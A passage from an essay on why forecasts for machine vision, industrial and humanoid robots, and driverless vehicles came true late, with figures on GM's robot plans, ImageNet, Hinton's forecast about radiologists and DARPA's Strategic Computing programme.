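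Many vision systems of the 1980s converted every picture to black and white by setting a brightness threshold and treating everything below it as black. In *The Role of Machine Sensing in CIM*, a study of computer-integrated manufacturing, Ayres and Funk (1989) identified the choice of threshold as the method's weak point. A cloud passing the factory window could change the light enough to move half the picture across the threshold.

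An object looks different from each viewpoint, which makes it harder for a program to recognise. A simple method is template matching, in which the program compares the picture point by point with stored images. Storing a mug at every 10 degrees of rotation takes 36 × 18 × 36 images, or about 23,000. Ten distances and ten kinds of lighting raise this to 2.3 million, even with nothing in front of the mug and no change to its surface. The program must also try each image at every position in the picture. A hand around the mug adds further cases without any obvious limit. Ayres and Funk judged that the computing needed all but ruled out template matching for recognising parts. They thought it more useful for inspection, where engineers had better control over the scene.

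Running the calculation backwards, from picture to scene, is also ambiguous, because different scenes can produce the same picture. A small mug nearby and a large one further off can cover exactly the same points in it. People work out which mug they are seeing from what they know about mugs and rooms, much as Pierce's native speaker filled in the words he missed on the train.

### The factory boom of the 1980s

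Companies tried to sell vision systems to factories because factories could remove much of this variation by fixing the lamp, the camera and the distance. A typical system cost $30,000 to $40,000 in 1984 (Bangert, *The Evolution of Machine Vision*, 2006). BusinessWeek's *Machines That Can See* (January 1984) reported total US sales of about $35 million a year.

Investors had high expectations for machine vision, largely because of General Motors. In the early 1980s GM surveyed its operations and suggested that it had over 64,000 potential uses for the technology. It then bought stakes in several vision companies and paid them to adapt their products. Zuech (2007), in *3D-Based Machine Vision in Automotive Production Lines*, recalls that vision companies included the figure in their share offering documents, and that their stocks were "hot" largely because of it. Forecasts for factory automation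 as a whole were also high. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Programmable Automation Industries* (1984), cited analysts who thought that sales of under $5 billion could reach $20 to $30 billion by 1990, but warned that published estimates varied enormously.

In late 1984, executives at Monitor Labs, a San Diego maker of air-quality equipment, predicted that vision inspection would grow by 25% a year and bring the company more than $20 million annually within a few years. They bought a vision firm in Ann Arbor in January 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Painful Decision to Leave Industry*, they put the business up for sale in the summer of 1986 after spending $4 million. Monitor's chairman said that the people who had to install the equipment and make it work put it near the bottom of their priorities. The day before, the robot maker GMFanuc had announced that it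 would cut about a third of its workforce because GM was cancelling orders.

Other vision companies had customers and still lost money. Machine Vision International, also based on Ann Arbor research, sold $4.0 million of equipment in 1984 and lost $3.2 million, according to the company profile on Inknowvation. In the first half of 1985 it sold $4.5 million and lost $1.4 million. Bolhouse (2000) later wrote in *More Vision for Less Money* that venture capital had kept some firms going for years without much revenue, which made them look more successful than they were.

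By the end of 1988 the industry had grown much more slowly than forecast at the start of the decade, and most venture capitalists had lost interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Company Trying to Beat the Odds on Machine Vision* (1988) also described a successful sale to Johnson & Johnson, which needed to check that each birth control pill was in the right place in its pack. The pills differed only slightly in colour. Johnson & Johnson tried 14 systems before finding a suitable one, from a company with seven employees, and ordered six at more than $70,000 each. The machine could check 100 tablets every two seconds. The job suited the technology unusually well because every pack had the same layout and a mistake could lead to a pregnancy and a lawsuit.

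Most of GM's 64,000 potential uses had still not appeared decades later. In 2021 the company had more than 2,000 machine vision cameras, about 3% of the earlier figure, according to the University of Michigan's *Deep Learning For Machine Vision* (2021), which describes a student project that GM sponsored. The comparison is rough because a potential use is not the same as an installed camera, and the later count may not cover the whole company. GM had never given a date for installing all 64,000. The share offerings turned its list of possibilities into something like a forecast.

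### What the experts thought in 1990

Ayres and Funk, whose study went through several versions between 1985 and 1989, still believed that machine vision was "about to take center-stage". The experts at a pattern recognition conference in Atlantic City in June 1990 were gloomier. Petkovic and Wilder published their remarks in *Machine Vision in the 1990s* (1991).

Dragutin Petkovic of IBM, who organised the panel, said that companies whose main product was vision equipment were not doing well. He thought that progress over the previous 10 to 20 years had come mainly from better sensors, processors and memory, while the basic understanding of vision remained poor. Engineers had to start almost from scratch for each new task. Joseph Wilder of Rutgers University said that almost every application needed custom-designed lenses and lighting. Machines could check whether a part was present and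 the right way round, but no robust method existed for finding subtle flaws on textured surfaces or complex shapes. Factories most wanted help with those jobs, such as inspecting surgical needles, razor blades and contact lenses. Some production lines moved 500 to 1,500 objects a minute.

Customisation explains much of the industry's trouble. A vision company had to do new engineering for nearly every customer, whereas a software company could write a program once and sell it many times. Jack Sklansky of the University of California, Irvine, said that a system for finding defects in oranges was little use for finding defects in microchips. Charles Swonger of the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan recalled that hundreds of vision companies had appeared and disappeared in the mid-1980s. Their accountants called the design work for each job a "nonrecurring" cost, but Swonger said it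 had turned out to be "terribly recurring". He expected better technology to come from military work, which in the 1980s had included cameras to steer the Defense Department's Autonomous Land Vehicle.

Robert Haralick of the University of Washington described a problem that money alone could not fix. A vision system is a chain of steps, and an engineer has to know how each step handles imperfect input to predict how the whole system will perform. Researchers had not published this information for most of their methods, so buyers were paying for systems without anyone being able to calculate in advance whether they would work.

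Masakazu Ejiri of Hitachi, whose field had already automated many steps in semiconductor production, was more hopeful. He expected processors running 200 million instructions a second and one-gigabit memory chips by the late 1990s or early 2000s. With these, he thought, "optimistically speaking", almost all of the day's application problems had a chance of being solved by then. Processors reached that speed in the 1990s, and the memory chips came at about the time he expected. But his examples of what machines could not do, such as recognising complex objects outdoors by day and night in all weather, were still unsolved in 2002. If they are generously counted as broadly solved by 2015, the slip is 13 years and the slip ratio is 25 ÷ 12, or about 2.1.

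Vision companies did much better in the 1990s by keeping to narrow jobs, above all in electronics. According to Wilson (1997), in *Market growth demands customer focus*, North American sales exceeded $1.3 billion in 1996, with about $800 million coming from systems designed for one type of application. If the $35 million market of the early 1980s had grown at the 25% a year predicted by executives at Monitor, which left the industry after less than two years, it would have reached only about $640 million by 1996. Surveys count different things, but the executives were probably not far wrong about the industry's growth.

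### Learning from labelled pictures

In all of these systems, people decided what the program should look for. They wrote rules for finding edges, corners or blobs, and chose among dozens of methods by trial and error. An alternative existed by 1989, when Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. Banks later used its successors to read cheques. For more varied images, researchers lacked both the examples and the computing power to train such networks. How much of the delay either shortage explains is still disputed.

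Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues supplied the examples with ImageNet, a collection of web photographs first published in 2009. It grew to about 14 million images, which paid online workers sorted into categories. Because ordinary people had taken the photographs, they varied in the ways that factory engineers had worked to prevent. A dog might appear in shadow, from behind or half hidden by a sofa.

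From 2010 the team ran a yearly contest. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and then labelled new ones. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and the judges counted an error if none was right. The best error rate in 2011 was about 26%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto cut it to 15.3%, while the runner-up's rate was 26.2%.

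Their program was a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever it occurs. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output, and so responds to larger combinations, such as a wheel or an eye. The program learns its filters in training rather than having people design them. It guesses the label of a photograph, compares its guess with the right answer and slightly adjusts about 60 million numbers to make the right answer more likely next time. The Toronto team made about 90 passes through the photographs, which took five or six days on two graphics processors.

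To deal with image variation, the researchers also cut slightly different sections out of each photograph and mirrored them, which gave up to 2,048 versions of every picture, and they altered the colour and strength of the light. The network had to give the same answer for all of them. It adjusted its filters until the differences between pictures of a mug mattered less than the differences between a mug and a bowl, rather than storing 2.3 million mugs.

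By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had labelled a sample of the test pictures himself and got about 5% wrong. As with the telephone calls that Microsoft used for speech, machines had matched people on one test. The categories included about 120 breeds of dog, which are easier for a machine to tell apart than for a person, and the photographs usually showed their subject clearly.

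The new method also reduced the custom engineering that had hurt the industry. A company could take a network already trained on ImageNet and retrain it on a few hundred or a few thousand pictures of its own product. Far fewer inspection jobs needed a new program, though many still needed careful lighting.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In autumn 2016, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The five years ended in 2021 and the ten this autumn.

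Hospitals have hired more radiologists since then. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. In September, Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiology was also the country's second-best-paid medical specialty, with an average income of $520,000. Demand for radiologists stayed high even though US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

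Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has a good case for some kinds of image. In a Swedish trial of over 100,000 women, published in 2025, AI sorted mammograms by risk so that most needed only one radiologist to read them instead of the usual two. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and they found 29% more cancers than in the group screened without AI.

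Variation between images, an old problem, also caused a new kind of failure. In 2018 John Zech and his colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that they performed worse on X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training examples. They also found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient. Since pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's X-rays than in another's, a network could do well in training by recognising the hospital, but this did not help it with X-rays from elsewhere.

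Radiologists also do more than read scans. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which they spent only 36% of their time reading scans. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Faster reading may even have increased their workload, because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner.

General AI models have been catching up with radiologists on difficult images. In a September 2025 test of 50 hard cases, practising radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and OpenAI's GPT-5 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, above the trainees. The gap has probably narrowed further with the newer models of late 2026. If Hinton's prediction meant a machine that outperforms radiologists across the whole range of their images, that had not happened by the end of 2025, four years after his first date, so his slip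 ratio is at least 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8. If it meant better detection of breast cancer with fewer human readings, he was only a few years late.

### Machine vision in 2026

Vision models now name common objects, read printed text and match faces reliably when the picture is reasonably clear, and they don't need special training for each task. General models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures can describe a photograph, answer questions about it or read a chart. A free phone app can now easily handle Papert's August targets, including the cigarette pack with writing on it.

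Ford has built two machine vision systems for its assembly lines, AiTriz, which uses live video, and MAIVS, which uses smartphone pictures at more than 700 stations, according to MENA TECH. They check whether workers have fitted the right interior trim and connected every electrical plug. Ford's Dearborn plant makes over 300,000 F-150 trucks a year in many configurations. Wilder listed such checks among the simple ones that machines could already do in 1990, but a company can now make them with a phone, on a product that varies from one truck to the next.

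The subtle flaws on the 1990 panel's list are harder. A factory may produce thousands of good parts for each bad one, so there are few pictures of defects to learn from, and the next defect may look like none of them. One solution is to train a program only on good parts and have it mark anything unusual. By about 2022 such programs had nearly perfect scores on the standard test, a collection of pictures from the German company MVTec. In 2025 MVTec published a harder collection, with transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes of lighting. The best methods scored below 60 out of 100, on average, at marking the damaged areas. Newer methods will have improved on this, but a change of lighting can still make a working system fail.

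Models also remain less dependable at exact measurement and at counting in crowded pictures than at saying what a picture shows. In 2024 researchers at Auburn University and the University of Alberta showed four leading models very simple drawings and asked questions such as whether two circles overlapped. On average, the models answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly. Later models have done much better, but they still tend to give wrong answers as confidently as right ones, which makes it hard for users to know when to check.

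Ford also learned how much of inspection depends on experience. Politis' *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short* reported that in June 2026 a vice president, Charles Poon, said the company had misjudged what AI could achieve in quality work without enough human input. This is only indirect evidence about cameras, since quality work involves much more than looking at parts. Rogelberg's *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (2026) reported that Ford had hired about 350 veteran engineers over three years, partly to train younger staff. At the same time, Ford announced its return to the top of the JD Power study of new-car quality for the first time since 2010.

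## Why did robots not spread through factories and homes as forecast?

General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983) compared this plan with the other public forecasts of the time. Allan and Timothy Hunt worked at the W. E. Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation in Michigan, and state officials had asked them how robots would affect jobs there. They concluded that robots would spread more slowly than most people expected, and robots spread even more slowly than the Hunts had predicted.

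### What a factory robot could do

A factory robot of the early 1980s was a jointed arm with a gripper or tool at the end. A worker taught it a job by guiding it through a series of positions and storing each one, and the robot then repeated the sequence. According to *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981), the machines on sale could return to a position to within 0.3 millimetres and handle up to 150 kilograms. Three joints were enough to reach any point within range, and three more in the wrist let the robot hold its tool at any angle.

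Most of these robots could not sense what was in front of them. If a car door arrived five centimetres too far to the left, the robot welded the spot where the door should have been. Engineers therefore had to deliver every part to the same place at the same angle. Picking a part out of a bin is easy for people but was extremely difficult for a robot, which had to find one part among many, work out which way it was lying and choose a grip that the other parts did not block. A child can put a nut on a screw when told to, but a robot needed instructions for every movement, including a path that kept its hand from hitting anything.

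Robots suited a limited range of work. The New York Review of Books pointed out that a firm making unique items might have to write a new program for each one. For millions of identical parts, fixed machinery built for the part usually worked better. Robots were best suited to production volumes between these extremes. GM first used them in die casting, where they handled red-hot parts in fairly small batches, and car makers later used them to weld and paint car bodies.

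### The forecasts for 1990

The United States had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982. Hunt and Hunt collected the other forecasts in the table below. Joseph Engelberger ran Unimation, the country's leading robot maker. Paul Aron and Laura Conigliaro followed the industry for investment firms. The University of Michigan and a society of manufacturing engineers ran the Delphi panel. Most of the panel's members worked for companies that bought robots.

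| Forecaster | Made | Robots in the US in 1990 | Robots sold in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engelberger | 1980 | 150,000 | 40,000 |
| Aron | 1981 | 94,000–95,000 | 21,575 |
| Robot makers' trade association | 1981 | 75,000–100,000 | none given |
| Conigliaro | 1982 | 122,000 | 31,350 |
| Delphi panel | 1982 | 150,000 | 33,333 |
| Hunt and Hunt | 1983 | 50,000–100,000 | none given |
| Outcome | | about 37,000 | probably about 5,000 |

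Hunt and Hunt gave a range because a small change in the assumed growth rate made a large difference to the number of robots forecast for 1990. Starting from 6,800 robots, growth of 30% a year for eight years gives about 55,000, and 40% gives about 100,000.

Forecasts about jobs were much more extreme. In 1983 members of Congress heard an estimate by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little that up to 4 million US factory jobs would be gone by 1990. Two other forecasters expected 1.5 million robot technicians by then, and *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be building robots, more than worked in the American motor industry.

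These figures did not fit the forecasts of robot numbers. Even with 150,000 robots, the most anyone in the industry expected, each robot would have had to replace 27 people to eliminate 4 million jobs, and 1.5 million technicians would have meant ten looking after each one. Hunt and Hunt estimated that 50,000 to 100,000 robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, or two per robot. The robot makers they interviewed were enthusiastic about their own prospects but complained about the "off-the-wall" predictions in the press.

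Ayres and Miller expected slower change. They called the growth from 200 robots in 1970 to 4,000 in 1980 a "virtual population explosion", but thought the move from manually controlled to programmable machines would take many decades.

### How late the forecasts were

By September 1991 the United States had 37,000 robots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). The number had grown by more than 20% a year since 1982, but it was only a quarter of what Engelberger had forecast.

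Hunt and Hunt's lower forecast of 50,000 robots came true about four years late, a slip ratio of 11 ÷ 7, or about 1.6. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) reported 53,000 robots at work in January 1995. The higher forecasts took much longer. In LaWell's *That Was Then* (2017), Jeff Burnstein, who joined the trade association in 1983 and later ran its parent body, said that the industry did not reach the numbers expected in the early 1980s until 2005. For a forecast made in 1982 about 1990, the ratio is 23 ÷ 8, or 2.9.

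Yearly sales fell even further short of the forecasts. The U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* counted 1,236 new orders in the third quarter of 1990, a rate of about 5,000 a year. American sales passed Aron's figure of 21,575 around 2012, when they reached 22,414, according to a U.S. International Trade Commission briefing (USITC, 2014). That took 31 years instead of 9, a ratio of 3.4. Sales took until about 2015 to reach Conigliaro's 31,350, even with Canada and Mexico included, judging by the 35,000 North American orders that Fortune (2017) reported for 2016, up 10% on the year before. The ratio for her forecast is about 4.1.

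### Which sales figures to believe

The sales figures for the 1980s disagree because they count different things.

| Figures | Probably counts | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association, in Tech Monitor | new orders | not given | 6,748 robots, $483m | 5,713 robots, $364m |
| Trade association, in Chicago Fed | deliveries by its members | 5,137 robots, $333m | 6,209 robots, $443m | 6,219 robots, $441m |
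| Commerce Department | robots made in the US | 6,534 robots, $226m | 5,466 robots, $276m | 6,150 robots, $251m |

Tech Monitor called its figures sales, but they look like orders, which drop as soon as customers cancel. *Robots* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago newsletter, listed shipments, which held steady in 1986 while companies delivered earlier orders. The Commerce Department left out imports, and its lower prices per robot suggest that it also left out some of the software, controls and engineering sold with the machines. The president of the largest supplier put the industry's 1985 sales at about $600 million, which is more than any figure in the table and may include whole systems.

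The growth in robot orders depends on which earlier figure is used. The Los Angeles Times article compared a record $517 million of orders in 1990 with $388 million in 1985, a rise of 33%. Measured against the $483 million in Tech Monitor, the rise is only 7%, less than inflation. The industry still fell far short of the $4 billion a year that some in the early 1980s had expected by 1990, according to Time.

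Shipments of American-made robots fell by a third, from $225.5 million in 1984 to $150.6 million in 1989, while imports doubled from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. Ignoring exports, the total was $314 million in 1984 and $332 million in 1989, so American factories were spending about as much on robots as before but buying more of them from Japan and Europe. The collapse of American robot makers was therefore partly separate from the slow spread of robots.

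Robot makers were partly responsible for the slow spread of robots in factories. American robots were often too complicated, according to the Commerce Department, and the Chicago Fed added that they were expensive and needed frequent maintenance. One large producer kept building hydraulic robots after buyers had moved to electric ones.

### General Motors changes its mind

GM accounted for about 40% of the American market, so halving its orders would shrink the market by a fifth. In September 1985 there was little sign of such a cut. GM expected to have about 10,000 robots in its plants or on order by the end of the year, while its 1982 plan had called for 5,000 in use by then. It had already raised its target for 1990 to 20,000 and then raised it again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*. GMF Robotics, the venture GM owned jointly with the Japanese company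 Fanuc, aimed for $500 million in sales by 1990.

GM's showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant, which opened in 1985 and cost $500 million. It had 260 robots and 50 driverless carts, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, part of a course project based on press reports. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) repeated the car industry analyst Maryann Keller's description of what went wrong there. In her account, robots meant to spray cars painted each other, technicians stopped the line for hours to fix software, and computers sent faulty instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars.

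Some trouble was predictable from the number of robots. Ayres and Miller listed an average of 400 hours between failures for commercial robots. If Hamtramck's 260 robots were about that reliable, one would break down roughly every hour and a half while the plant was running. Each station on an assembly line waits for the one before it, so a single stopped robot can hold up many others.

The plant's manager, Larry Tibbitts, recalled that production improved when GM took out the unproved and misapplied technology, though he gave more credit to involving the workers. Defects per car fell by 73% between 1986 and 1991. In California, GM had put an old plant under Toyota's management in a joint venture. Toyota reorganised the workers into teams and let them stop the line when they saw a problem. Without heavy automation, the plant became as productive as GM's high-tech factories, according to the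 University of Texas's *Failure Reasons*.

GM then cancelled orders. GMF lost $90 million of business from car makers, and its sales fell to $103 million in 1987, about the same as in 1984. Sales recovered to $223 million in 1990, less than half the target. Westinghouse, IBM and General Electric left the robot business, and Cincinnati Milacron, the largest American manufacturer, agreed in 1991 to sell its robot operation to a Swiss-based company.

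The Hamtramck plant now builds electric vehicles. In June 2026, Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* reported that GM had installed about 50 new Fanuc robot arms there to help attach components.

### What Hunt and Hunt noticed

Hunt and Hunt were more cautious than the robot industry mainly because they looked at what a factory had to pay for besides the robot. They took their costs from the consultants William Tanner and William Adolfson, who priced a robot for loading a machine at $55,000 and the complete installation at $125,000. The other $70,000 included conveyors and devices that turned parts the right way round ($15,000), design work ($10,000) and lost production during start-up ($10,000). In a $2.5 million welding system, the 12 robots made up only 34% of the cost. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* still put the share at about a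 third.

Cheaper robots therefore lowered the cost of a system less than buyers might have hoped. GMF claimed to have cut the price of a spot-welding robot from about $120,000 to $70,000. The same cut on the 12 robots in the welding system would reduce its total cost by only 14%. The rest of the cost was for engineering and equipment specific to one factory, much as it was for vision systems. When the product changed, the factory might have to alter the fixtures that held the parts and teach the robots again.

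Companies wanted a robot to pay for itself in two to three years, so a $125,000 installation had to save $42,000 to $63,000 a year. Users also warned Hunt and Hunt that getting a robot running took longer than expected. Engelberger himself had written that maintenance made it uneconomic to have fewer than three robots at one site. Three could cost $300,000 to $400,000 installed, so Hunt and Hunt expected only large firms to buy robots.

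Few people knew how to make robots work. One company advertised for an engineer with robotics experience, and only one application showed any, which was minor. GM's plan also relied heavily on unproven technology. The company wanted 5,000 assembly robots by 1990 and expected to install three-quarters of them after 1985. To be useful, such a robot might have to put together 8 to 16 parts perfectly, 14 hours a day.

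Their own forecast was still too high, probably because they trusted the car makers. They forecast a fairly narrow range for the car industry, 15,000 to 25,000 robots, because car makers had published their plans and had the most experience. They warned that a recession could make companies postpone robot purchases, but GM's cutbacks came in 1986 and 1987, when the American economy was growing.

Japan is the best evidence that the technology was not the only obstacle. In 1991 it had 176,000 industrial robots, nearly five times as many as the United States. Japan's count includes many simpler machines, but Ayres and Miller had found about three times as many robots there as in the United States in 1981, even when they applied the American definition. Japanese manufacturers were short of workers, while American ones could hire people for less than a robot cost. The Japanese government also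 offered tax incentives to companies that bought or leased robots. Under these conditions, robots that could only repeat taught movements spread quickly.

### The robot at home

Homes have none of these advantages. A household does not run two shifts, so a machine has fewer hours in which to earn back its price, and people will not install conveyors in their kitchens. Even so, Walter Weisel, a former president of the robot maker Prab, predicted in the Los Angeles Times in 1991, without giving a date, that personal robots for health care would "dwarf" the industrial kind.

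Bill Gates's *A Robot in Every Home*, published in *Scientific American* at the start of 2007, reported that a South Korean ministry hoped to put a robot in every home there by 2013. Many Korean homes still had no robot of any kind in 2026. Counting from 2006, the goal has therefore taken at least 20 years instead of 7, a slip ratio of at least 20 ÷ 7, or about 2.9. Gates also quoted the Japanese Robot Association, which expected the personal robot industry to be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025. Robot vacuum cleaners, by far the most common household robots, brought in about $9 billion in 2024.

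Robot vacuum cleaners succeeded because vacuuming is an easy job for a robot. The floor is flat, the machine rarely has to grasp objects, and it can go over a missed patch the next day. Cooking, laundry and tidying are harder because they all involve handling objects that move, bend or break. The American company iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 and sold tens of millions of robots, but its attempts to expand beyond floor cleaning had little success. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after years of competition from cheaper Chinese machines.

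In 2000 Honda introduced ASIMO, a walking robot the size of a child, hoping that such machines would eventually help people at home. It stopped developing ASIMO in 2018 and never put it on general sale.

### Humanoid robots and their dates

Humanoid robots have a head, two arms and usually two legs, so that they can work in places designed for people. If this design succeeds, a humanoid could walk up to an existing workbench and use the tools on it without a special conveyor or fixture, which would remove the cost that Hunt and Hunt identified.

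Elon Musk of Tesla has made the best-known forecasts. In August 2021 he said that Tesla would probably have a prototype humanoid robot, later named Optimus, in 2022, and he showed one in September 2022. His forecasts of when the robots would do useful work have been much less accurate.

| Forecast | Made | Date announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: a prototype | August 2021 | 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
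| Tesla: Optimus does useful tasks in its factory | April 2024 | end of 2024 | by January 2026, some basic tasks but no material use |
| Tesla: several thousand robots doing useful work | January 2025 | end of 2025 | not reached |
| 1X: tests in a few hundred to a few thousand homes | March 2025 | end of 2025 | in October 2025 it was taking orders for delivery in 2026 |

In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development. He had forecast that it would be useful in the factory within eight months, and 21 had passed, at least 2.5 times as long. The basic tasks might count as useful work on a lenient reading, but Musk had also said that Tesla might be selling the robot to other companies by the end of 2025.

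The Norwegian-American company 1X priced its household robot, Neo, at $20,000. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it in 2025, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling it from another room. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X said that buyers could book a remote operator for chores the robot had not yet learned, which would let a stranger see inside their homes.

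Other companies delivered more by choosing narrower jobs. Figure, a Californian company, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in South Carolina. They had run for about 1,250 hours, or about 50 seconds per part. In a warehouse in Georgia, Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, moved over 100,000 plastic containers in roughly a year and a half. Both companies' robots worked for paying customers, but their jobs closely resemble the machine loading that robots were already doing in 1982.

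The market research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Most came from Chinese makers such as AgiBot and Unitree, and many went to laboratories, schools and shows. Factories installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024.

### Brooks on hands and homes

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot and later Rethink Robotics, whose two-armed factory robot sold poorly, and since 2018 he has published forecasts about robots with specific dates. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that humanoid companies were training their machines on the wrong data. Many of them planned to train neural networks on video of people working or on recordings of people controlling robots remotely, both of which are mainly visual.

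People depend heavily on touch when they use their hands. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, many of them in the fingertips. Brooks described an experiment in which the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson numbed a volunteer's fingertips and asked the volunteer to take a match from a box and light it. The volunteer could still see and move normally, but fumbled and took several times as long. A video of someone lighting a match contains almost none of this touch information, so Brooks concluded that a robot can't learn the skill from any amount of video. He added that researchers have established ways of recording sound and images but not touch.

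Brooks also argued that full-size walking robots are unsafe near people. They stay upright by constantly correcting their balance, which takes a lot of energy. Weight rises with roughly the cube of height, so a robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much and does far more damage when it falls. Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres away from a walking robot, which is hardly possible in a kitchen. He expected successful robots to be called humanoids but to have wheels and simple grippers.

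The argument about touch may be too strong, since lighting a match is a harder test than most housework. People who control robots remotely usually feel little or nothing of what the robot holds, yet they can still use it to wash dishes and fold clothes, though slowly. A good enough program should manage the same tasks with the same cameras and grippers. Companies are also adding touch sensors. Figure said that the fingertips of the robot it introduced in October 2025 could detect a force of three grams.

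Robots have also begun to handle unfamiliar rooms. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a two-armed wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It made mistakes, but a robot of the 1980s could not have attempted the task.

The strongest factory result so far came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and a 4% failure rate is high for a car plant. At one part a minute, the robot would fail about 34 times in the 14-hour day that Hunt and Hunt had in mind. These failures may matter little if the robot notices when it drops a part and picks it up again, but if a worker has to walk over each time, the factory saves much less labour than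 it seems.

That month, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Ayres and Miller divided the abilities robots lacked in 1981 into two groups, one for sensing and one for learning and planning. A language model that can work out how to move a humanoid through a task is a good deal of progress on planning. How far the simulated result carries over to sensing is much less clear, because simulators poorly reproduce the feel of cloth, food and wet plates. A household robot has to handle all of these, often with a child or a pet nearby.

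## Why have driverless vehicles taken more than forty years?

In October 1983 DARPA, which had paid for Harpy in the 1970s, published *Strategic Computing*, a ten-year plan to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. The agency meant to apply the research to three military projects: an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, a system to help naval commanders run a battle, and a driverless vehicle.

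The planners gave the example of a scout vehicle that could cross up to 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h. It would plan its route from a digital map, steer round unexpected obstacles, identify targets and report back. They estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the day ran 30 to 40 million.

The plan included timelines to 1993 for each project and the abilities it depended on. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted dates that would persuade Congress, but Robert Kahn, who had conceived the programme, thought it unrealistic to fix such goals in advance.

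### Speech did better than vision

Under the speech targets in a May 1983 draft, computers were to understand connected speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office and 500 words in a very noisy place such as a cockpit. The draft gave no dates for these targets, but the whole programme was due to finish in 1993.

By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon University recognised 1,000 words with over 90% accuracy while keeping pace with the speaker, according to the Good Science Project, which studies research agencies. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that 10,000-word systems were running by the end of the programme and counts speech as an area where results exceeded the plan's numbers. But these systems were demonstrations. Consumers could not buy continuous dictation until 1997, and the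 pilot's assistant, which was supposed to use the cockpit version, never went into service.

The vision targets fared much worse. The planners expected machines to interpret three-dimensional scenes by 1992, using a trillion instructions a second, and to do reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993. DARPA had dropped both goals by 1987. Roland and Shiman found that vision fell further short of the plan than any other AI ability, and that researchers were less hopeful about it in the early 1990s than ten years earlier. Faster computers helped them process more images, but they had no general method for working out what an image showed.

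One likely reason for the difference is that speech can be broken into a short list of parts. DARPA's researchers reduced spoken English to 48 sounds and silence, and could use the statistics of word order to choose between similar words. Nobody had a comparable list for everything a camera might record from a moving vehicle.

### The vehicle's milestones

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, or ALV, near Denver. It was an eight-ton box on eight wheels, three metres high, with a camera behind a large opening in the front. A historical appendix to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the ALV's yearly speed targets.

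| Ability | Date in the plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a road at up to 10 km/h | 1985 | 3 km/h in May 1985, 10 km/h by 1986 |
| Avoid simple fixed obstacles on a road | 1986 | steered round plastic bins at up to 8 km/h in 1987 |
| Drive off-road at up to 5 km/h | 1987 | 3.5 to 5 km/h in trials from August 1987 |
| Drive off-road at 10 km/h | 1989 | not reached before DARPA cancelled the vehicle in 1988 |
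| Follow a road at 80 km/h | 1990 | the ALV's best speed was 20 km/h, in 1987 |

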